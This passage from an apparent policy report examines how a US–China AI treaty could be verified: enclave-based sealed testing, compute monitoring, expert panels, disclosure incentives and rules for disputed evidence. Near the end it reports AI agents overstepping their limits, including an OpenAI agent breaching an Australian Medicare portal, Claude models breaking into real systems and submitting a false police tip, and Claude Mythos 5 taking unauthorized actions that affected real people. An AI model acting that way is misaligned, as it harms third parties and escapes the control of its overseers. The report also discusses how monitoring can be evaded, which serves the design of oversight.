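A full rehearsal would catch many such errors. The two teams could run the whole test on an open-weight model, share every transcript, fix the faults and then freeze the software before loading A's model. Trask and colleagues' procedure similarly lets each party provide a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practice on. The sealed program could also count how often the model ran out of tokens, refused a task or hit a broken computer, and release those counts with the result. B would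 learn a little more about the model from each count, but much less from a few totals than from the transcripts.

Rehearsals can't fully replace skilled testers, who bring out a model's best performance by reading its failures and trying something else. In a sealed test, B's experts can't do this because they don't see the model's answers. Another AI system could adjust the prompts inside the enclave, and the network's guidance accepts such automatic tuning, but it may not match a determined human team. If B's experts see the answers, they will leave with some knowledge of what A's model can do. The mixed team that seemed the most promising measurer is therefore hard to combine with the strictest protection of secrets. A sensible compromise might be to let the experts read only the model's attempts at practice tasks and keep the final tasks sealed.

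### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

A low score means little if A later switches to a stronger model. Schnabl and colleagues' system can prevent this for any service that runs inside enclaves. Before answering a question, the enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the test record and stops if they differ. The user gets a signed statement with each answer. The prototype works for a small model, but B cares about A's internal research. B isn't a user there, so it wouldn't receive the signed statements, and A decides which computers have enclaves.

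Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes adding equipment to existing data centers, including network taps that would copy the traffic between chips. The operator would have to commit to a record of the work before knowing which parts inspectors would examine. Inspectors would then choose parts at random and recompute them on isolated machines. If the approved model didn't reproduce the recorded output, the operator would have to explain the discrepancy.

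Random checks are good at catching large violations but can miss small ones. If an undeclared model did 1% of the work, 500 checks would miss it less than 1% of the time. If it did 0.1%, they would miss it about 61% of the time. Comparing answers is also inexact, because the same model can answer the same prompt slightly differently, even with the randomness set to zero. Inspectors have to allow for small differences without allowing cheating, and Baker and colleagues treat this as one of the engineering problems that verification has to solve.

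Engineers have begun building such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes, which should make the results more believable than a company's own demonstration. Both projects are still small, using racks in research facilities, while a leading developer has hundreds of thousands of chips.

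Even a flawless system at A's declared data centers would leave gaps. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks:

- confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the declared process
- confirm the test results
- account for all the computing at known data centers
- make sure that no large hidden ones exist

A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation least likely to be caught. If the chances of catching four kinds of violation were 95%, 90%, 80% and 30%, and the 30% was for a hidden data center, a state that planned carefully would build a hidden data center.

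Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of checks that fail in different ways. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical checks could still be circumvented until engineers make substantial progress. They also consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months, which leaves out running a finished model on a few chips.

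### Whether the secrets would really stay secret

Daley calls the inspected state's side of the problem "filterability". A monitoring system is filterable if it can separate the fact needed to verify the treaty from everything else the inspectors might learn. The inspected state must also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not meet this requirement.

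The techniques above partly meet this requirement. An enclave running software that both parties have approved can limit its official output to one bit, and A can use the attestation to check which software handled its model. That is probably enough protection against a competing company or a curious cloud provider, as Google's willingness to try it suggests.

A state can also try to get at the secrets by looking for flaws in the chip, tampering with it before delivery, or measuring its power use and radio emissions for clues about the calculation. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. The UN board thinks this form of confidentiality is unlikely to hold against everything a state can do, and Daley describes filterability against a state as "conjecture". He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but none of these involved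 a whole inspection system under attack by an intelligence agency.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* is more hopeful. It argues that several layers of shielding and sensors favor the defender, because an attempt to cheat fails if any layer catches it even once. This is a good reason to expect states to hesitate to tamper with a jointly guarded site. It is less reassuring to a model's owner, because detecting a theft doesn't make the stolen model secret again.

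No enclave can stop B from combining the dates and results of A's tests with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases to estimate how fast A's program is moving. Daley warns that better AI will make such inferences easier, including from data that B collected years earlier. He expects a vicious circle in which A shares less because it fears this, B becomes less certain and demands more access, and A's fears grow.

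Current tools therefore don't meet the filterability requirement for a rival's most valuable model. They come closer when a leak would do less harm. After practicing on open models, A could submit a closed model that it had already replaced, while both states' intelligence services try to steal planted secrets from the test site. A successful theft would show the engineers what to fix, and A would lose only an outdated model. If no theft is detected or reported, that is some evidence that the site is secure, but not proof, because a service that found a way in might save it for the real test.

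## What shared scientific assessments can contribute

Joint testing is difficult largely because a state has to expose its secret model to a rival's experts. A scientific assessment requires much less openness, because experts from many countries review existing evidence and write down what they agree on, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. Two government-backed groups now do this for AI.

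### Who writes the assessments

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 of them wrote it. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, including China.

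The nominees gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the text, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it. Governments therefore couldn't block text they disliked, but they also aren't committed to defending it. The mix of reviewers could also affect Beijing's trust in the report. Two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University. However, the companies that commented on the draft include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI but no mainland Chinese developer.

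The second group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets its membership at 40, with no more than two from any country. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and produce one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. The United States and China have two members each, and Russia has one. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) lists the Chinese members as Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Haitao Song, who heads an AI institute in Shanghai.

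The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on July 1. That report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

Critics have questioned the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report leaves open how the panel secures its independence. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

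The two groups also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers are members, and the panel cites the Safety Report when it describes the problem of late evidence. Agreement between the two groups is therefore weaker support for a finding than agreement between separate teams.

### How Washington and Beijing have responded

US government support has weakened. The Commerce Department backed the first Safety Report in 2025. US officials commented on earlier drafts of the second but declined to back the final version, and it is unclear why. Many American researchers still helped write it.

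The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. Six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American representative called the panel and a related forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States did take part when the panel presented its report in Geneva in July. A White House adviser spoke there about adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

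The United States objected to the UN's role before the panel had published anything. It might accept the same findings from another body. But because it opposed the panel from the start, it could easily reject a later finding that would trigger inspections of American laboratories.

China has been more supportive, though partly for other reasons. Its representative asked the UN panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop the skills and equipment to use AI) as a "core issue". China is also creating its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed its founding agreement. In Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organizations worldwide to pool their AI tests. The Fudan University article praised the panel for giving countries a common set of evidence, and called for more independent testing because companies' self-assessments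 are not enough. Beijing has not adopted this academic view as policy.

There is some evidence that the Safety Report has influenced law in both countries. Tanner and colleagues summarized an anonymous discussion in which participants observed that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on the report. A shared vocabulary is modest progress, but it would help negotiators who have yet to agree on what counts as a "major risk".

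### What the experts found about measurement

The United Nations panel's first finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them. The companies under evaluation design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel called evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions that could assess AI independently "embryonic". Bengio and colleagues call the weak connection between test results and real-world danger an "evaluation gap".

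The Safety Report also warns that extra computing power at run time may undermine rules based on training compute. On research automation, the UN panel cites a test in which AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel called these results "a floor, not a ceiling" because newer models are better.

These findings would be useful in a negotiation, even though no treaty could take a trigger directly from them. A government that proposed relying on training compute alone would have to argue against a report that American and Chinese scientists both helped to produce.

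Both groups also describe an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but if they wait for proof, they may act after the harm is done.

An adaptive standard is one response to this, but the parties still have to choose how much evidence is enough. Suppose stricter checks do 10 units of harm, and starting them too late does 100 units if the danger is real. The checks are then worth starting once the probability of danger passes 10%, which is far short of proof. A state that worried more about its secrets might put the harm from the checks at 40 units and want to wait until the probability reached 40%.

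Scientists can't settle that disagreement, but they can estimate the probability and leave governments to set the threshold in advance. The Group of Scientific Experts similarly designed a seismic network without judging whether it was good enough for a test ban. The 2026 edition of the Safety Report already includes some work of this kind, with forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

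### Why a finding could not start an inspection today

Neither group runs tests. The UN panel is mandated to analyze existing research, so its findings can be no better than what others have published. Its account of Claude Mythos Preview relied mainly on publications by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The panel led with the software flaws that the model had found, although Epoch AI had reported stronger evidence of the model's skill at exploiting them. The panel also wrote that the discovery of flaws in Firefox had risen by 1,000%, but its own figures show fixes rising from 20–30 a month to 423, an increase of at least 1,300%. This error matters little in a general survey, but the threshold for stricter verification could fall between those two percentages.

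Neither group can demand to see an internal model. The UN panel's founding resolution gives it no power to require data from a company or a state. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI. That may be the most serious gap for a rival government, because a state could put its strongest model beyond the panel's reach by moving it to a defense laboratory.

Shared assessments are published slowly compared with how fast AI changes. The 2026 Safety Report covers evidence from before December 2025. If the next edition appears in February 2027, someone who consults the current one in January 2027 will be relying on evidence about 14 months old. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow between 4-fold and 11-fold in 14 months.

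Both groups can publish faster when they need to. The UN panel described Mythos Preview within 12 weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and the Safety Report's team has published interim updates such as *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025). But faster publications get less checking. Oweke notes that the UN panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

Inconsistent wording is also a problem. Suppose a treaty required stricter checks once the UN panel found that AI progress was accelerating. In its preliminary report, the panel wrote in one chapter that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities" and in another described progress as "potentially accelerating". Two governments could quote the report accurately and still disagree about whether the panel had made the finding.

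A chart in the same report is much more precise. It shows an index of about 40 AI tests rising by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. Nobody had asked the panel a question that required such a number, but if the treaty's trigger had been the index rising at least 1.5 times as fast as before, the panel could have reported that it had been met.

### Two ways to connect science to binding rules

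Governments have faced this problem with global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the research, and its member governments help choose the questions and review the drafts. They then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, but the scientists can refuse wording that contradicts their longer report.

This procedure makes it hard for governments to reject the findings later. In 2021, every member government, including those of major oil exporters, approved the statement that humans had unequivocally warmed the planet. But a few governments can also get useful material removed by objecting to it. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, governments deleted a summary's charts of emissions grouped by countries' income, although the charts stayed in the longer report. Oweke puts a full assessment cycle at six to seven years and reports that approval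 has become harder as climate change has become more political. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold during a six-year cycle.

Requiring governments to approve an assessment would make it even less suitable as a trigger for stricter verification, because a state facing inspections could object to the sentence that would lead to them.

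The Montreal Protocol (1987) limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties must reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels convened at least a year earlier. They can then tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The change binds every party about six months later, and no national parliament has to ratify it.

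In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew, they agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date for industrialized countries up to 1996.

| | IPCC | Montreal Protocol panels | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments help to choose them | The parties to the treaty | The panel, within a broad mandate |
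| Usual cycle | Six to seven years | Four years at most | One year, plus briefs |
| Do governments approve the text? | They approve the summary line by line | No | No |
| Link to binding rules | Indirect, through separate negotiations | The parties must review the limits | None |

The ozone experts had advantages that AI experts lack. Each chemical has an agreed number for how much ozone a ton of it destroys, so the parties can total the effects of different chemicals. Governments report their production and trade every year, and scientists can check those reports against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions later fell. Industry could also develop substitutes, and no country expected CFCs to give it a decisive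 military lead.

### What an AI version would need

An AI treaty could still borrow the Montreal Protocol's method. It would have to begin with fixed questions that experts must answer with a number and a range. For example, experts might estimate how much training compute it now takes to match last year's best score on the agreed tests. Suppose they answer that it takes a third as much as last year, with a range from a half to a fifth. A compute trigger of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then fall to 1 × 10²⁶ on the central estimate, and to 1.5 × 10²⁶ or 6 × 10²⁵ at the ends of the range. If the treaty stated in advance that the central estimate counts, neither government could choose the end that suited it.

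Each expert could submit an estimate, and the panel could use the median, which one biased member can hardly move. Suppose seven members estimate that training has become 2, 2.5, 2.8, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5 times as efficient. The median is 3. If the last member changed 5 to 50, the median would still be 3, while the average would jump from 3.3 to 9.7. The median would not protect against a government that controlled half the members, so a limit on members from each country, like the UN panel's, would be important.

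Governments could approve the questions line by line, as they do the summaries of climate assessments. They would be more likely to agree on the questions because nobody would know the answers yet.

The experts would also need a timetable that the parties could not postpone. Before the General Assembly created the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the panel's working groups report twice a year and release preliminary drafts without waiting for the final review. If each report took a month to write, the evidence would never be more than about seven months old. In that time, the tasks AI can complete would become 2 to 3.4 times as long, which is still a large change but far smaller than under the Safety Report's current schedule.

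A right to data would be harder to win. The experts would need training totals, a list of each state's strongest models (including internal and military ones) and the results of agreed tests, but not the models themselves. The data would have to come from inspectors and mixed testing teams rather than the states' own unchecked reports, so an assessment could add to joint testing but not replace it.

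The treaty would also need a rule for turning an answer into a decision. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote works among nearly 200 parties, but between two rivals it would give each a veto, the same weakness as in MIRI's draft treaty. The same remedy would work here. The new compute trigger could take effect 60 days after the report unless both governments rejected it. Either government could propose a better method for the next report without delaying the current one.

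The main objection to such a rule is that it could ruin the experts' independence. Governments have little reason to interfere with the UN panel now, because nothing follows automatically from its findings. Ukraine still objected to the Russian member over his links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations. If a finding could trigger a laboratory inspection, the United States and China would care much more about who sat on the panel, and might choose members for their loyalty. Even the scientists who met in Geneva in 1959, who seem to have argued in good faith, split along national lines.

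This danger is greater when experts judge one state's model than when they estimate something that applies to both sides, such as how fast training is becoming more efficient or whether a test has become too easy. A panel therefore seems better suited to updating the triggers than to deciding whether a particular model has crossed one. The mixed testing team could make that decision.

Governments could try part of this without a treaty. The UN panel has offered to take on tasks from member states. The briefs it has announced so far cover subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, and a brief comparing American and Chinese capability tests would fit its mandate. If Washington refused to work through the UN, the two governments could ask a small group of their own scientists the same questions and publish the answers side by side.

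## When evidence is withheld or disputed

A panel or a mixed testing team can only judge the evidence it receives. The people who hold that evidence often have reasons to withhold it, and many of these people aren't cheating.

### Why evidence goes missing

A state may hide a lead in AI so that rivals don't hurry to catch up or demand inspections, or it may hide a weakness so that rivals can't exploit it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) says that Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars because it feared that inspectors would find weaknesses in its forces.

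Companies withhold evidence to protect their training methods and sometimes other people's security. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude misbehaved on real websites, but leaves out the organizations' names and some details. The organizations had asked not to be named, and Anthropic wanted to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. It briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government agencies. That seems reasonable, but a Chinese official reading the public version would have had little to judge the cases by.

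Coe and Vaynman explain why honest states refuse inspections. An arms agreement has to make each side open enough that the other would probably catch it cheating, but not so open that the other would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements, and then no agreement is possible.

Their model shows how much detection an agreement needs. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a state has no reason to cheat if:

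(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves the two sides, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding instead of being punished, and k is the cost of the effort. If λ is 10%, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2, the other side must detect at least 33% of secret efforts. If G doubles to 200 and nothing else changes, it must detect 89%. More powerful AI would therefore require more openness, even though each side would have more to hide.

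Iraq is the clearest case of an innocent state that looked guilty. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq was good at hiding weapons, so finding no direct evidence did not reassure them. Coe and Vaynman think the failed inspections contributed to the 2003 war.

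### Why silence is hard to read

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why hiding evidence might be pointless. Suppose state A's best model has a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. A can prove the score or say nothing, and it wants state B to think the score is low. If B expected a score of 50 on average when A was silent, A would reveal any score below 50. B would then expect silence to mean a score between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so A would also reveal any score below 75. This reasoning, which economists call unraveling, repeats until A would gain by revealing any score except 100. If unraveling worked between governments, B could assume the worst about any state that stayed silent.

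Unraveling can stop early if proving a score would expose secrets. Suppose A would accept that exposure only if proof lowered B's estimate by more than 30 points. States with scores above 40 would then stay silent, and B would estimate their scores at 70 on average. If stricter verification begins at 50, one in six of the silent states would be below the trigger. If a reduction of more than 10 points were enough for A to prove its score, the silent states would all have scores above 80, and B could safely assume that a silent state had crossed the trigger. Better protection for secrets during testing would therefore also make silence more informative.

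Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, find that everyone may reveal what they know even when disclosure has a cost, especially if extreme outcomes are fairly common or the cost varies. AI might have such extreme outcomes, since a secret breakthrough could matter far more than ordinary progress.

The more serious problem for a treaty is that B may not know whether a result exists. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this point to the economist Ronald Dye, who showed in 1985 that someone hiding a result can then pass for someone who has none. Suppose three in four states have tested their best model, and those that haven't can't prove it. States with scores above about 67 will stay silent. Half of the silent states will have no result and half will be hiding a high one, so B's best estimate for any of them is 67,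 which is 28 points too low for a state that scored 95.

A state can also reveal only part of its evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of an investor who hides poor returns by pretending to have a shorter trading record. A developer could similarly run a test 20 times and hand over only the 12 favorable results.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reviews two further reasons for silence. A seller may avoid collecting data so nobody can ask for it, and a state could likewise avoid testing its strongest model. A seller may also withhold good news because disclosing it would make later silence harder to explain. A state with a harmless score of 30 this year might not report it if it expected to score 60 next year.

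Jin and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment without these complications. One player saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, so silence should have suggested a low number. Even after 45 rounds, guessers still guessed too high when the other player stayed silent, and silent players took advantage of this. Guesses improved when the researchers told players how often people with each number had stayed silent. Two rival governments would have far too few past cases to calculate such rates.

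The players inferred too little from silence, while American officials inferred too much from Iraq's silence. A treaty can reduce both errors by requiring tests on fixed dates, with both sides present and every attempt recorded. If a result is then missing, it can't be because nobody ran the test.

### Evidence that an accuser can't show

B may also have evidence about A that it won't share. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, studied intelligence about secret nuclear programs. They argue that states often want to reveal violations but hold back because the details would expose their sources and methods.

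President Kennedy accepted that tradeoff in 1962, when he published photographs from U-2 spy planes to prove that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. The photographs were convincing, but publishing them did considerable damage to future intelligence gathering, according to Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*. The Trump administration later publicized intelligence without the details, and allies including Germany and Japan publicly complained.

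An international body can encourage states to share intelligence if it keeps secrets well. Carnegie and Carson found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, got better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But states that supply intelligence gain some influence over the inspectors. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing is risky for both the spies and the inspectors but thinks effective verification depends on it.

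In a treaty between two rivals, a secretariat that kept secrets well could receive an intelligence file from one of them and use it only to decide which sites to inspect.

A state that detects a violation may have another reason to stay silent. Carnegie and Carson show in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing a violation can encourage more violations, because other states learn that cheating is common or feel threatened and respond in kind. American leaders concealed other countries' nuclear progress when they thought it was irreversible and likely to lead others to imitate it. If Washington learned that a foreign laboratory had secretly passed a threshold for stricter verification, it might say nothing for the same reason. The absence of an accusation is therefore weak evidence that everyone is complying.

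### How much a test result should change minds

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has crossed the trigger. An agreed test detects 80% of real crossings and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where A hasn't crossed. In 1,000 such situations, A would have crossed in 100 and not in 900. The test would be positive in 80 of the 100 and 90 of the 900, so the probability that A has crossed after a positive result is 80 ÷ 170, or 47%.

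A second, independent test would be positive in 64 of those 80 cases and in 9 of the 90. Two positive results therefore raise the chance to 64 ÷ 73, or 88%.

| What B learns | Chance that A has crossed |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One positive | 47% |
| Two positives, independent tests | 88% |
| Two positives, partly shared methods | 59% |
| One positive and one negative, independent tests | 16% |
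| No positive reported, honest reporting | 2.4% |
| No positive reported, half of positives suppressed | 6.6% |

A second positive adds less evidence if the two tests share tasks, tools or prompts, because the same error can affect both, just as one wrong constant spoiled every estimate of Soviet yields. The 59% assumes that the second test repeats the first result half the time and is independent otherwise. If it always repeated the first result, the chance would stay at 47%. A second team should therefore write its own tasks and choose its own tools, within rules that both sides have accepted.

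When A hides positive results, the absence of a reported positive is weaker evidence that no crossing has occurred. If A reported honestly, 830 situations would have no reported positive, and 20 of them (2.4%) would be crossings. If A hid half of all positives, there would be 915 such situations, and 60 of them (6.6%) would be crossings. A government willing to accept a 5% risk could keep light checks in the first case but not in the second. It would also have to guess how much A was hiding. If A hid every positive, the absence of a report would leave the chance of a crossing at 10%.

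### How late the evidence can be

Two incidents in 2026 show how slowly evidence can pass even between friendly parties. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

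OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

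On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model had been inventing example tasks and carrying them out on random web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that disclosure to October 7, 81 days after the tip.

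Much of the delay occurred because the companies didn't know what was in their own records, and neither was hiding an AI program from an enemy. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests, and found three break-ins to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

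This is an example of Dye's problem, since a rival that heard about only three break-ins in July could not have told whether Anthropic was hiding the fourth or had not found it. The episode is also a good argument for outside reviewers, because staff found the missing transcripts while preparing for one.

OpenAI has since introduced an internal process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A treaty would have to go further. If the reporting deadline started only when a developer discovered an incident, the developer could avoid having to report by not looking. The parties could instead require developers to search their records every month and submit a signed report, even if they found nothing.

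The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing would need the same attention to detail. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

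### When doubt becomes a tactic

Even complete and timely evidence leaves some uncertainty, which a treaty's opponents can use against it. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) asked why governments had agreed on verification for some treaties but not others. Gallagher later concluded, in a book on the test-ban negotiations, that the assumptions behind American policy had shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement.

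Daley builds on this work, using the argument over three inspections or seven as an example of a wider pattern in which politicians decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. Opponents of a test ban also assumed that it would be easy to muffle an explosion in a large cavity, and treated any chance of this as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide the work. Both sides made technical claims, but the science alone didn't support either side's standard for tolerable risk. Daley expects the same kind of dispute over AI, where opponents could present each imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

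Standards can also shift with politics. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, complained that many Republican senators judged the New START nuclear treaty by a very different standard than they had applied to President George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty. Secrecy makes this easier. *Politics of verification* argues that supporters and opponents of arms control both exaggerate, and that the public can't tell who is right because most of the evidence is classified.

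Officials can also doubt evidence sincerely, because two honest officials who start with different levels of trust will draw different conclusions from the same test. In *Wellen and Ford*, a 2010 exchange, the former US arms control official Christopher Ford said that anyone should be cautious about verification, and that conservatives tend to trust an adversary's good faith a little less.

Suppose one official puts the chance that A has crossed the trigger at 2%, and another puts it at 30%. After one positive from the test in the example, their estimates would rise to 14% and 77%. After two independent positives they would be 57% and 96%, and after three, 91% and more than 99%. Replication would therefore shrink their disagreement from 63 percentage points after the first positive to about 8 after the third.

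Agreed testing procedures are the best reply to the claim that verification is all politics. Daley himself recommends that the parties agree in advance on which threats to test for, disclose who funds the work, have other teams repeat it and publish confidence intervals. A panel with security clearances could do the sensitive parts and release its conclusions and ranges. Anyone who wanted more access would then have to show tested evidence of a gap.

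The parties would have to agree on the test's error rates before using it. If the first official could claim after seeing the results that the test gives false alarms 30% of the time, three positives would leave that official only 28% confident that the model has the capability. Trials on models whose abilities both sides already know would make such a claim hard to defend.

Replication also has to produce new evidence. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions that affected real people in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared 80 days later, alongside an independent report. Rereading the same transcripts can correct a misinterpretation, but it can't show how often the model would take such actions in new runs.

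Replication doesn't determine whether a 57% chance is high enough for a government to act on, so the parties would still have to set that threshold in advance. Daley also concedes that a panel can't create shared assurance if the parties don't trust it.

### Rules for missing or conflicting evidence

A treaty could deal with gaps and contradictions in four main ways.

| Rule | If a result is missing | If results conflict | Main weakness |
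|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks by default | They begin when the deadline passes | They begin unless a retest clears the model | An honest mistake can bring in inspectors |
| Right to challenge | The other state can demand a test or visit | The other state can demand a retest | The challenger may be looking for secrets |
| Technical panel | Experts judge the explanation | Experts weigh the results | The states may deadlock over the members |
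| Each state judges for itself | Each draws its own conclusion | Each draws its own conclusion | Nothing obliges the other state to respond |

Missing evidence and conflicting evidence need different rules. The inspected state usually controls whether a result arrives, so it should bear the consequences when one doesn't. If stricter checks began automatically after a missed deadline, the state couldn't avoid them by hiding a high score, and its rival wouldn't have to guess why the result was missing. A single extension of perhaps two weeks would allow for power cuts and broken equipment.

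Automatic checks are harder to justify when the evidence conflicts. In the 1,000 situations above, sending inspectors after one positive result would lead to 170 visits, 90 of them unwarranted. Requiring two independent positives would reduce this to 73 visits, nine of them unwarranted, but would miss 36 of the 100 real crossings. As a compromise, the parties could agree that a first positive triggers a retest and an order to preserve all records. A second positive, or a refusal to allow the retest, would then bring in the inspectors. If the retest were negative, a panel could order a third test, so that neither state had to accept the result the other preferred.

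A right to challenge is most useful for suspicions that the regular tests don't cover, such as a hidden data center. Each side would need a yearly limit on challenges, or it could use them to look around the other's laboratories. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He recommends a rapid challenge process with graduated consequences, from closer inspection to the loss of market access.

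A panel could also settle disputes about secrecy. Anthropic shows some outside reviewers the passages it removes from its public risk report on Mythos Preview and asks them whether the removals are appropriate. Similarly, a treaty panel could review documents that one state withholds from the other and judge whether withholding them is appropriate.

Letting each state judge the evidence for itself requires no new institution, and governments will do so privately whatever the treaty says. But if this were the only rule, it would bring back disputes like the one over Soviet nuclear yields.

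Whichever rules the parties choose, they should apply them the same way in every case. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Iran tried to exploit inconsistencies in how the IAEA had reported violations by Iran, Libya and other countries. A state facing inspections will look for an earlier case that the secretariat treated more leniently.

### Whether joint trust is strictly necessary

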